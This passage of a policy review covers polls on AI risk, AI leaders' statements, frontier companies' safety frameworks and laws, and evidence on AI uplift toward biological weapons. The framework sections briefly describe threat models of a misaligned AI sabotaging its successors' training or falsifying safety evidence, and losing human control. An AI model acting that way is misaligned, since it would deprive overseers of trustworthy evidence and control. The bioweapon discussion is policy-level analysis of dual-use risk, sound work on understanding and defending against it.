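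Experts seem to differ from the public partly because they expect more benefit from AI. Many of the AI scientists surveyed by Bao and others saw both high risks and high benefits. They might agree with a worried voter about the danger and still want development to continue.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that in 2025, 83% of 212 public respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 46% of 76 academics and industry professionals. Asked about the future, 77% of the public and 51% of the practitioners expected a negative effect. More than half of the public respondents and about a fifth of the practitioners thought AI brought no net benefit to any of the areas listed.

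These percentages are little guide to the views of the general population. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media and a website where people exchange survey answers, and 30% of the public respondents worked in technology. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 39% said AI was having a negative impact, though about half were unsure or didn't answer. Loakman and Lin's comparison between groups is somewhat more useful, since both groups were mostly European and similar in age. Both thought AI does the most harm to the reliability of information, which agrees with Pew's American results.

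### Differences by party, age, sex and country

Before 2026, there was little sign of a political divide in the United States over the fear that AI could end humanity. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it. Concern among liberals has since risen by 19 points. Concern among conservatives has hardly changed, even though President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China will gain an advantage.

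Democrats may have become more suspicious of AI as they came to associate it with an administration they distrust. They used to trust AI more than Republicans did. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

The size of the partisan divide varies with the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap in strong opinions, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks "very serious". A moderate chance of extinction seems like a very serious risk, so many Republicans are either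 using "moderate" loosely or not connecting that chance with how they rate AI's risks.

Clearer Thinking asked people to rate 16 concerns about AI and found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Women were slightly more worried than men, as were more spiritual people, but all the characteristics in its model together explained only 8% of the variation. The lowest-rated concern, by a clear margin, was that AI systems themselves might suffer.

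Evidence on age is mixed. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60. But in late May, YouGov (2026) found that adults under 45 were more likely than older people to think AI was moving at about the right pace (28% against 18%). The polls used different age bands, so these results could both be true if the youngest adults are more worried than people in their thirties. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, with Generation Z the most pessimistic.

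Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew researchers asked people in 25 countries whether AI's growing role in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans and a median of 34% across all the countries. In the UK, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026 and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it, and 24% thought AI was positive for humanity. Disinformation topped the list of harms in an earlier British survey, the one that University College London compared with AI researchers' views.

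None of this shows what people outside the United States think about extinction or loss of control. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on attitudes to AI. More than a quarter covered the United States, while China accounted for 8%, Japan for 6%, and India and South Korea for just under 6% each. Almost none of the empirical studies dealt with artificial general intelligence. Biały and colleagues also found that people judge AI by its use. They tend to support it where it assists human experts, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust it in surveillance. People in different countries may therefore have different things in mind when they answer a general question about "AI".

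### Settled belief or recent news

The public's unease about AI appears to predate the events of the summer, since opinion on the pace of AI did not jump in September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought so at 63% in February, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in September. YouGov had already found 71% in early May. Quinnipiac's respondents were about as likely in September as in March to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

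The share of respondents who saw AI's impact as negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Reuters called this a "new high" in anxiety, as it was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. Each poll of this size has a margin of error of about three points, and the difference between two of them has a margin of about four, so the rise could be chance.

Democrats and Republicans may have moved in opposite directions even though the total stayed steady. In YouGov's May poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. Differences between the pollsters' methods could explain some of this, but probably not all of a 16-point drop among Republicans. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have changed Republicans' views about the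 speed of AI without changing how much they fear it, which would fit the flat trend in conservatives' views on extinction.

Some attitudes toward AI have hardened since 2024. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Rutgers found that the share who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Using AI doesn't seem to reduce worry, since 48% of daily users were worried, about the same share as among everyone else.

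Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell especially fast among young adults. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to do so fell from 31% to 27% in a year, but among people aged 18 to 29 it fell from 30% to 20%. The share of that age group with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

Fear of job loss has grown gradually and appears in every poll format. Fear of extinction is harder to judge. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, so many people had recently heard AI developers describe their technology as dangerous. Only 26% in the Politico poll thought the industry's warnings were a marketing stunt. Many people's concern about extinction may depend more on whom they believe than on any account of how it would happen, and it can change when the experts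 or politicians they trust change their message.

Pollsters at The Argument, an American magazine, expect opinion to move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, and one of them fears it will take a crisis. They compare AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that Americans didn't want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, but they hadn't shown how badly Republicans would suffer in the 2022 elections after the court did so. An AI disaster could change the ranking of fears just as abruptly, and the type of disaster that had just happened would probably move to the top.

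## What AI company leaders say and what their safety policies track

Axios writers privately ask almost every AI leader, "What AI risk worries you most?" Almost all of them name a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly for anyone to stop, according to a July 2026 *Behind the Curtain* column. The leaders' public statements cover more dangers, and their companies' safety policies treat biological weapons as one risk among several.

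### Private answers and signed statements

Axios asks everyone the same question, so its account is better than a collection of stray remarks. But it gives no names and no count, so "almost all" could mean nine people out of ten or 90 out of 100, and most of them could work at the same three companies. Axios also describes the pathogen in its own words, which may merge answers about a lone terrorist with answers about a state weapons programme. Executives may be franker in private, though they know they are talking to reporters.

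The question is also about worry rather than likelihood, and the writers call the scenario plausible rather than likely. The column cites the Delphi study's figures in support, but they don't separate pathogens from other harms.

On 4 June 2026, several of these leaders signed a public letter about biological weapons. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter, published the text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NSCEB, a US commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signers (NSCEB, 2026).

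The signers ask Congress to require screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA or make the machines that produce it. These companies would have to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify that customers are legitimate, and keep records so that investigators could trace orders. Williams (2026) reported in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* that a bill with similar requirements for DNA sellers, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, was already before Congress.

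The letter is more cautious than the private answers. Its signers call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and say that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. One of them is Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology". Someone could therefore sign because they think screening DNA orders is a good way to stop an attack, without ranking a pathogen first among AI risks.

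Earlier, in May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed an even less specific statement. The single sentence, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signers didn't have to agree on how AI might cause extinction, and it mentioned pandemics only as a comparison.

Amodei gives a much fuller account in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He imagines a country of geniuses appearing in a data centre and asks what a national security adviser would worry about. He gives five answers:

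1. The AI systems might act against people on their own.
2. Individuals or small groups might use them for mass destruction.
3. Governments or companies might use them to seize power.
4. They might put many people out of work and concentrate wealth.
5. Such rapid change might have indirect effects that nobody foresees.

Amodei worries most about biology within the second group. He argues that people with the skill to make a biological weapon have rarely wanted to use one, and that AI could give the skill to people who do. But he writes that people should probably worry substantially more about the third group, and he includes AI companies among the actors who might seize power. His published view therefore differs from the answer Axios heard from almost everyone.

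### Leaders who rank the risks differently

Other leaders' public answers also vary. In July 2025, Altman described three frightening possibilities: an adversary gets superintelligent AI first and uses it to attack, people lose control of an AI system, or society comes to rely on AI so heavily that it ends up in charge without anyone intending it. His examples of the first included a biological weapon. In June 2025, Hassabis said he was more concerned about AI in the wrong hands than about job losses. The frontier company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned about automated AI research.

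Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, rejects the idea that AI threatens human existence. He argues that today's language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. The AI agents of 2026 have made his claim about planning harder to defend. His argument about desire is an objection to loss-of-control scenarios, but it has little bearing on the pathogen scenario, in which a human intends the harm.

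### What the safety frameworks track

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it does when a model has them. These policies are better evidence of what a company is prepared to act on than interviews are. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that eight include conditions for halting development plans. None of the 12 companies is Chinese, but Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops the Intern models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025.

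OpenAI was still applying its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026. Anthropic issued version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

| Developer and version | Risks tracked | What triggers action | Pathway to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | A model helps novices make known weapons, removes bottlenecks to large cyber operations, or speeds up AI research | Outlined for weapons and cyberattacks, incomplete for self-improvement |
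| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel; misaligned AI; automated research | A model significantly helps people with basic training, replaces scarce weapons experts, could commit lasting sabotage, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Outlined for weapons, incomplete for the others |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | A model reaches a level of ability that could lead to severe harm without further safeguards | The company works back from possible routes to severe harm |
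| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks, including large-scale fraud | A model gives significant help towards a catastrophic scenario (no release) or uniquely enables one (development stops) | The company starts from catastrophic outcomes and lists scenarios |
| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Test scores, such as answering more than one in 20 restricted requests | Outlined for weapons; mainly traits such as deception for loss of control |
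| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Biological and chemical threats; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control | "Yellow lines" give early warning and "red lines" mark unacceptable risk | Scenarios combine a setting, a source of threat and an ability |

All six developers track biological weapons, and all but Anthropic track cyberattacks. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, possibly because it defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as something like an existential threat or a "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Most of the frameworks also cover AI doing AI research, although Meta's 2025 version does not.

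The policy versions from Meta, xAI and Shanghai predate the agents of 2026, and companies revise these documents often. Anthropic has issued five versions since February 2026. In May it rewrote its threshold for novel weapons to more closely match the threat it had in mind (Anthropic, 2026).

Companies that track the same risk can set quite different thresholds. For AI research, OpenAI's upper level, "Critical", applies when AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A superhuman research agent would also qualify. One of Anthropic's tests is a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year would bring two years'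 progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

A model that tripled the pace of research could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI says that at its Critical level it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. At its own threshold, Anthropic plans tighter security, close monitoring of its AI development and outside review, but says it can't by itself guarantee safety at that level.

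The two companies also measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares the model with the best AI of 2023. A new model can cross OpenAI's threshold even if it gives people no more help than a rival's existing model. OpenAI's baseline makes sense for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but crossing the threshold doesn't show how much risk the new release adds.

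#### How far the pathways go

OpenAI tracks a risk only if someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For biological weapons, it describes how AI could help a novice with basic technical training carry out an attack, which would make attacks more frequent. Its tests cover five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon.

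The entry for self-improvement is less complete. In it, AI research accelerates, new abilities and dangers appear faster than the company can detect and control them, and people may lose control of the system. The entry does not specify what these dangers are or how any of them would kill thousands of people.

Anthropic's entry on misaligned AI has a similar gap, though its first steps are fairly specific. An AI system that does much of the work inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. This sabotage would then raise the odds of a "later global catastrophe", which the policy doesn't describe. The policies can still be reasonable, since a company can guard against sabotage without knowing what it would lead to. But tracking a risk doesn't mean that anyone has worked out the whole pathway.

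#### How binding the policies are

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, favours honesty about such limits over promises that a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

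OpenAI has a similar clause. It may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer.

### What the frameworks leave out

None of the six developers sets a threshold for job loss or for a government's use of AI against its own people. OpenAI's framework also has no threshold for Altman's third possibility, in which society drifts into dependence on AI. This is largely because these documents are meant for risks that a developer can reduce by restricting its models. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with a weapon, but customers pay for the same abilities that could put accountants out of work.

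OpenAI's selection criteria also make slow harms less likely to be tracked. A tracked risk must have a plausible pathway, be measurable and severe, not be possible in the same way without frontier AI, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mass unemployment could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would develop over years, and governments could respond with taxes, benefits and retraining. Permanent dictatorship is harder to exclude because it would be severe and impossible to remedy almost by definition. It might still fail the measurability criterion, because nobody has a good test for how much a model contributes to it.

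The company says it dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because the risk didn't meet its criteria and needs solutions across society. It handles political manipulation through its product usage rules. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. A risk can therefore be missing from the framework because the company can't test for it, so the framework doesn't rank risks by severity.

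Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage rules and research on social effects deal with other concerns. The policy covers power concentration indirectly. One reason Anthropic gives for monitoring automated research is that it could rapidly upset the global balance of power. For AI capable of such research, it recommends that every developer restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with its models. But this is one of the recommendations that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow if its competitors don't.

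### Legal definitions

Developers' policies now also have to satisfy lawmakers, who have made their own lists of risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk.

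| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, if a model gives expert-level help |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Only if a model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, including acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No |
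| Minimum harm | No fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident |

SB 53 excludes most slow harms because the damage has to come from a single incident. A million separate $2,000 scams would cause $2 billion in damage but wouldn't count, and neither would wages lost to automation. The law also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, which leaves out one of the main ways AI could help concentrate power.

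The EU's definition is broader. Under the code, companies should also look beyond the four risks in the table for other threats to health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code lists concentration of power as an example. But companies have to assess the four named risks in every case, so these will probably get most of the attention.

To meet both sets of rules, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It covers all four of the EU's named risks and uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI therefore has two definitions of severe harm. The one in its own framework requires "thousands" of deaths or "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage. If those terms mean at least 2,000 deaths and at least $200 billion, that threshold is at least 40 times as high for deaths and 200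 times as high for damage.

OpenAI had dropped manipulation a year earlier but included it again in the second document. It calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and sets no detailed levels for it. Regulation can thus lead a company to list a risk before the company has a developed way to measure it.

### Whether the companies' interests explain their warnings

Critics have long suspected that AI companies stress dramatic risks because they benefit from doing so. In 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few firms in control of the industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that AI executives who ask governments for regulation have a conflict of interest. Both had interests of their own, since LeCun's employer was then giving away its models and Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry.

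Warnings about AI could benefit the company that issues them. They advertise how powerful its product is, and they could lead to strict rules, which favour firms that can afford to comply. Talk of terrorists also directs attention to other people's wrongdoing and away from job losses or a concentration of power, for which the companies themselves could be to blame.

The June letter gives this suspicion some support. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out that the companies' own technology helped create the threat, yet the signers ask for new duties for DNA suppliers but not for limits on AI models. However, the request also makes sense without a selfish motive. Biosecurity specialists had argued for decades that DNA orders should be screened, and screening can stop an order whichever AI model the customer used, including one that anybody can download. Several heads of DNA companies also signed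 the letter.

The safety frameworks are harder to explain as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic both track AI research that they carry out themselves, so some of the danger they describe would come from their own work. Acting on the frameworks also takes time and computing power. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company gave a model its first Critical rating, for cyberattacks, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. Monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

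Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The Michael Dukakis Institute praises OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but objects that OpenAI both sets the "Critical" threshold and assesses whether it has been met. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, makes a similar criticism of internal judgement at that company. OpenAI says its team for assessing catastrophic risks still exists, although the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded it in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

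AI company leaders have test results that others lack. They see what a model can do before its release, and their testers can use versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests. Their views therefore deserve weight on the early steps of a pathway, but less on later ones, such as whether an attacker could produce a working weapon and how far a disease would spread, because biologists and public health officials know more about those. Model tests also can't show how many people want to start a pandemic. Even the combined results from every company would not be enough to rank an engineered pandemic above a dictatorship.

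People outside the companies name some of the same dangers. The Delphi panel, which has few members from frontier companies, and the national security practitioners both put deliberate misuse as their top concern. These groups aren't fully independent of the developers, since they learn about new models partly from them. Still, it is unlikely that so many people worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks only because AI companies want them to.

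This agreement doesn't extend to power centralization, which was the Delphi panel's second-highest concern but for which none of the six developers has a threshold. The whole reason may be that it is hard to measure, but a threshold for it could also restrict the company itself. Self-interest is therefore a more plausible explanation for the risks the companies omit than for the ones they include.

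## Biological weapons: the stages, the evidence and the dispute over bottlenecks

Company leaders name an engineered pathogen more often than any other AI danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that fear in a randomised trial. Novices who could use AI were no more likely to finish the core of a laboratory exercise in making a virus than novices who had only the internet. AI models have improved a great deal since the trial, and specialists disagree about whether its result reflects how hard laboratory work is or how weak the models of 2025 were.

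Policy documents commonly divide a biological attack into broad stages: forming the intent, learning how, obtaining materials, producing the agent and releasing it. AI could help at several of these stages, but how much depends on what the attacker can already do.

### Two threat models

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) separated the risks of language models, which power chatbots, from those of biological design tools, which developers train on biological data to help scientists design proteins and other biological agents. More than 50 experts discussed the same distinction at a roundtable in June 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), they thought chatbots may let more people attempt dangerous work, while design tools may extend what skilled people can do.

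The two threat models give different answers to the five questions:

| Question | Novice with a chatbot | Skilled group or state with design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the harm? | A person or small group with little training | A well-resourced team or a government programme |
| What does AI add? | Explanations, plans and help when something goes wrong | Better designs, fewer failed experiments and a partial substitute for rare experts |
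| What steps lie between? | All five stages, most of them new to the attacker | The same stages, but the team already has people and laboratories |
| What could stop it? | Limits on information and materials, or failure in the laboratory | Mainly deterrence, then detection and public health measures |
| How does the harm reach catastrophic size? | The disease has to spread by itself | The disease spreads by itself, or the group produces and releases a great deal of the agent |

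The answers on stopping an attack largely follow ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), which describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. A lone attacker may fail without information and materials, but to stop a state, other countries mostly have to rely on deterrence.

Warnings often combine the many possible attackers from the novice model with the most dangerous weapons from the expert model. That combination needs its own evidence, because a novice who can't do ordinary laboratory work can't do much with an advanced design. Mixing the two models can also lead people to underestimate the risk from experts, since a trial in which novices fail doesn't show what a state laboratory could do.

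### Evidence at each stage

| Stage | AI's known contribution | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | People have sought AI's help with dangerous biology, often for unclear purposes | Observed for the requests, assumed for any rise in the number of attackers |
| Knowledge | Novices do much better on computer-based biology problems | Shown in experiments |
| Materials | AI can advise people, but they still have to obtain the supplies | Assumed |
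| Production | Novices with 2025 models had no clear advantage in finishing laboratory work | Tested without a clear effect; experts disagree about newer models and skilled users |
| Release | Little public evidence | Assumed |

The best evidence on intent comes from Anthropic, which disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that two of the cases involved research that enhances dangerous viruses. Scientists also do such research to prepare for pandemics, and Anthropic says it is difficult to tell what a user intends. The company concluded that state actors of concern carry out significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses, but not that attacks with Claude's help are imminent.

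These cases fit the expert model better than the novice one. They show only that people already interested in such work tried to use AI for it. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* suggests that chatbots could radicalise or help recruit people, which would increase the number of attackers, but it calls many of the risks it discusses speculative.

The June 2026 letter on DNA screening addresses the materials stage. The 2025 trial can't show whether AI helps someone obtain materials, because the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory. Participants still had to choose what they needed from a list. Those with AI made their first requests sooner, but were about as likely as the others to ask for the right things.

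The number of deaths after a release depends on how far the disease spreads and how lethal it is. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), a reprint of a newsletter by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, points out that viruses are typically either very lethal or very contagious, but not both, and that this trade-off is hard to overcome. But a disease can kill millions without being very lethal. If it infects half of humanity and kills one in 200 of those infected, about 20 million people die. With the same spread, it would have to kill one in five of those infected to reach LEAP's threshold of a tenth of humanity.

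Natural pandemics have killed millions, so this part of the pathway has a precedent. But no deliberate attack has come close, and it is only assumed that AI could help someone cause a disease as deadly as LEAP's threshold requires. AI can also hinder the last stage by helping scientists analyse a new virus and develop a vaccine sooner.

### Uplift studies

Studies of biological uplift compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs scored markedly higher on written planning tasks when they had AI, although none of their plans was fully workable. This is evidence about how well skilled people can plan on paper, but it doesn't show whether they could carry out a plan.

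In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is strong evidence that AI helps novices at the knowledge stage.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public test of production. From June to August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, attempted tasks that model making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions and received safety training but no scientific instructions. The organisers randomly gave 77 participants access to leading AI models with the safety filters off, while the other 76 could use only ordinary websites and videos.

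Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. On one basic task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

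Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Nine participants succeeded, too few for the trial to detect anything but a very large effect on completion. The trial does rule out the idea that mid-2025 chatbots turned most novices into capable laboratory workers within two months. But the successes also slightly weaken the case for relying on inexperience as a barrier, since five of the nine had no AI, although they did have a laboratory, free materials and no need to hide what they were doing.

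Earlier studies of planning found even smaller effects. In 2024, the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without a language model. OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students the same year and found small improvements that were not statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now very old. A participant in the 2025 roundtable complained that the research then guiding policy dated from 2024 and had tested models created in 2022.

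### Why developers apply stronger safeguards

AI companies don't claim to have proof that their models would enable an attack. OpenAI first applied its stronger biological safeguards in July 2025, to an agent product. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic has given more detailed reasons. In June 2026 it treated its Mythos 5 model as able to help with known weapons but below its threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic still applied expanded safeguards at release because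 it treats the model as able to help with known weapons. It is therefore concerned about both known and novel weapons, though its judgments rest on tests of knowledge and planning.

Safeguards also block some legitimate biology work. In August, Anthropic cut blocked biology requests on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work with obvious harmful uses (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). By November, it was offering one underlying model in two forms: Fable, which has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos, which organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

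### The dispute over hands-on skill

Sceptics accept that chatbots know a lot of biology but argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on both threat models and found it young, often speculative and limited in its methods. They concluded that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. Several of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, which sell AI models, so readers may suspect self-interest in reassurances as well as in warnings.

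Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. A novice with a protocol may know what to do but not notice when something has gone wrong. Standard AI tests mostly don't measure this knowledge. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines the gap between what such tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

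Sceptics can also cite the history of weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that past programmes depended heavily on how well they managed people and passed on know-how, and that secrecy and poor management held several of them back. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed, and it killed people with a chemical weapon instead. A chatbot can't easily fix secrecy or poor management within an organisation. But the Soviet Union built a vast biological weapons programme, so organisational problems are a much weaker barrier for a determined state than for a cult.

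Recent evidence from ordinary science partly supports the sceptics. Researchers now use AI widely, but it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge but failed to apply it. The score may also understate their ability, because the criteria were based on what each laboratory decided, and another choice could sometimes have been just as good.

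Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" ranges from rare expertise to ordinary skills that people can learn, and that the simplest forms of misuse need only the ordinary skills. They work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. If they are right, a lack of experience would mostly delay a patient attacker rather than stop one.

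The other part of the reply is that some failures in the 2025 trial that were put down to poor laboratory skill came from AI's mistakes. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed a planning step that needed only a computer. Twelve of the 77 people in the group finished the task, so most of the 56 seemed to have failed at the hands-on work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had started the laboratory work with a workable plan. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

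The models had often given wrong advice at the planning step. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of these errors and cope better with badly worded questions. The null result is therefore a poor guide to today's models. Hands-on skill still seems to matter, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Those 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case an average novice with a workable plan would succeed less than 41% of the time.

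The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* takes a middle position, that physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening". Most participants in the dispute could probably accept that, but it leaves open how fast the bottlenecks are weakening and for whom. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help answer this for novices. For skilled groups, it would take a test of whether AI helps experienced people at the laboratory bench, which none of the uplift studies described above examined.

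### AI-designed viruses

In August 2026, Stanford researchers reported that they had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus not seen in nature. The work concerned viruses that infect bacteria, which doctors hope to use against infections. It shows experimentally that an AI system's design for this kind of virus can be turned into a working virus in the laboratory.

The result doesn't show that AI can design a virus that infects people or predict how a new disease would spread through a population. The designers were trained scientists with a laboratory, so the result is relevant to the expert model but provides almost no evidence about novices. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, treats the result as a reason to build several layers of defence while there is still time. Defences take years to build, so one can accept this view without believing that a weapon is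 close.

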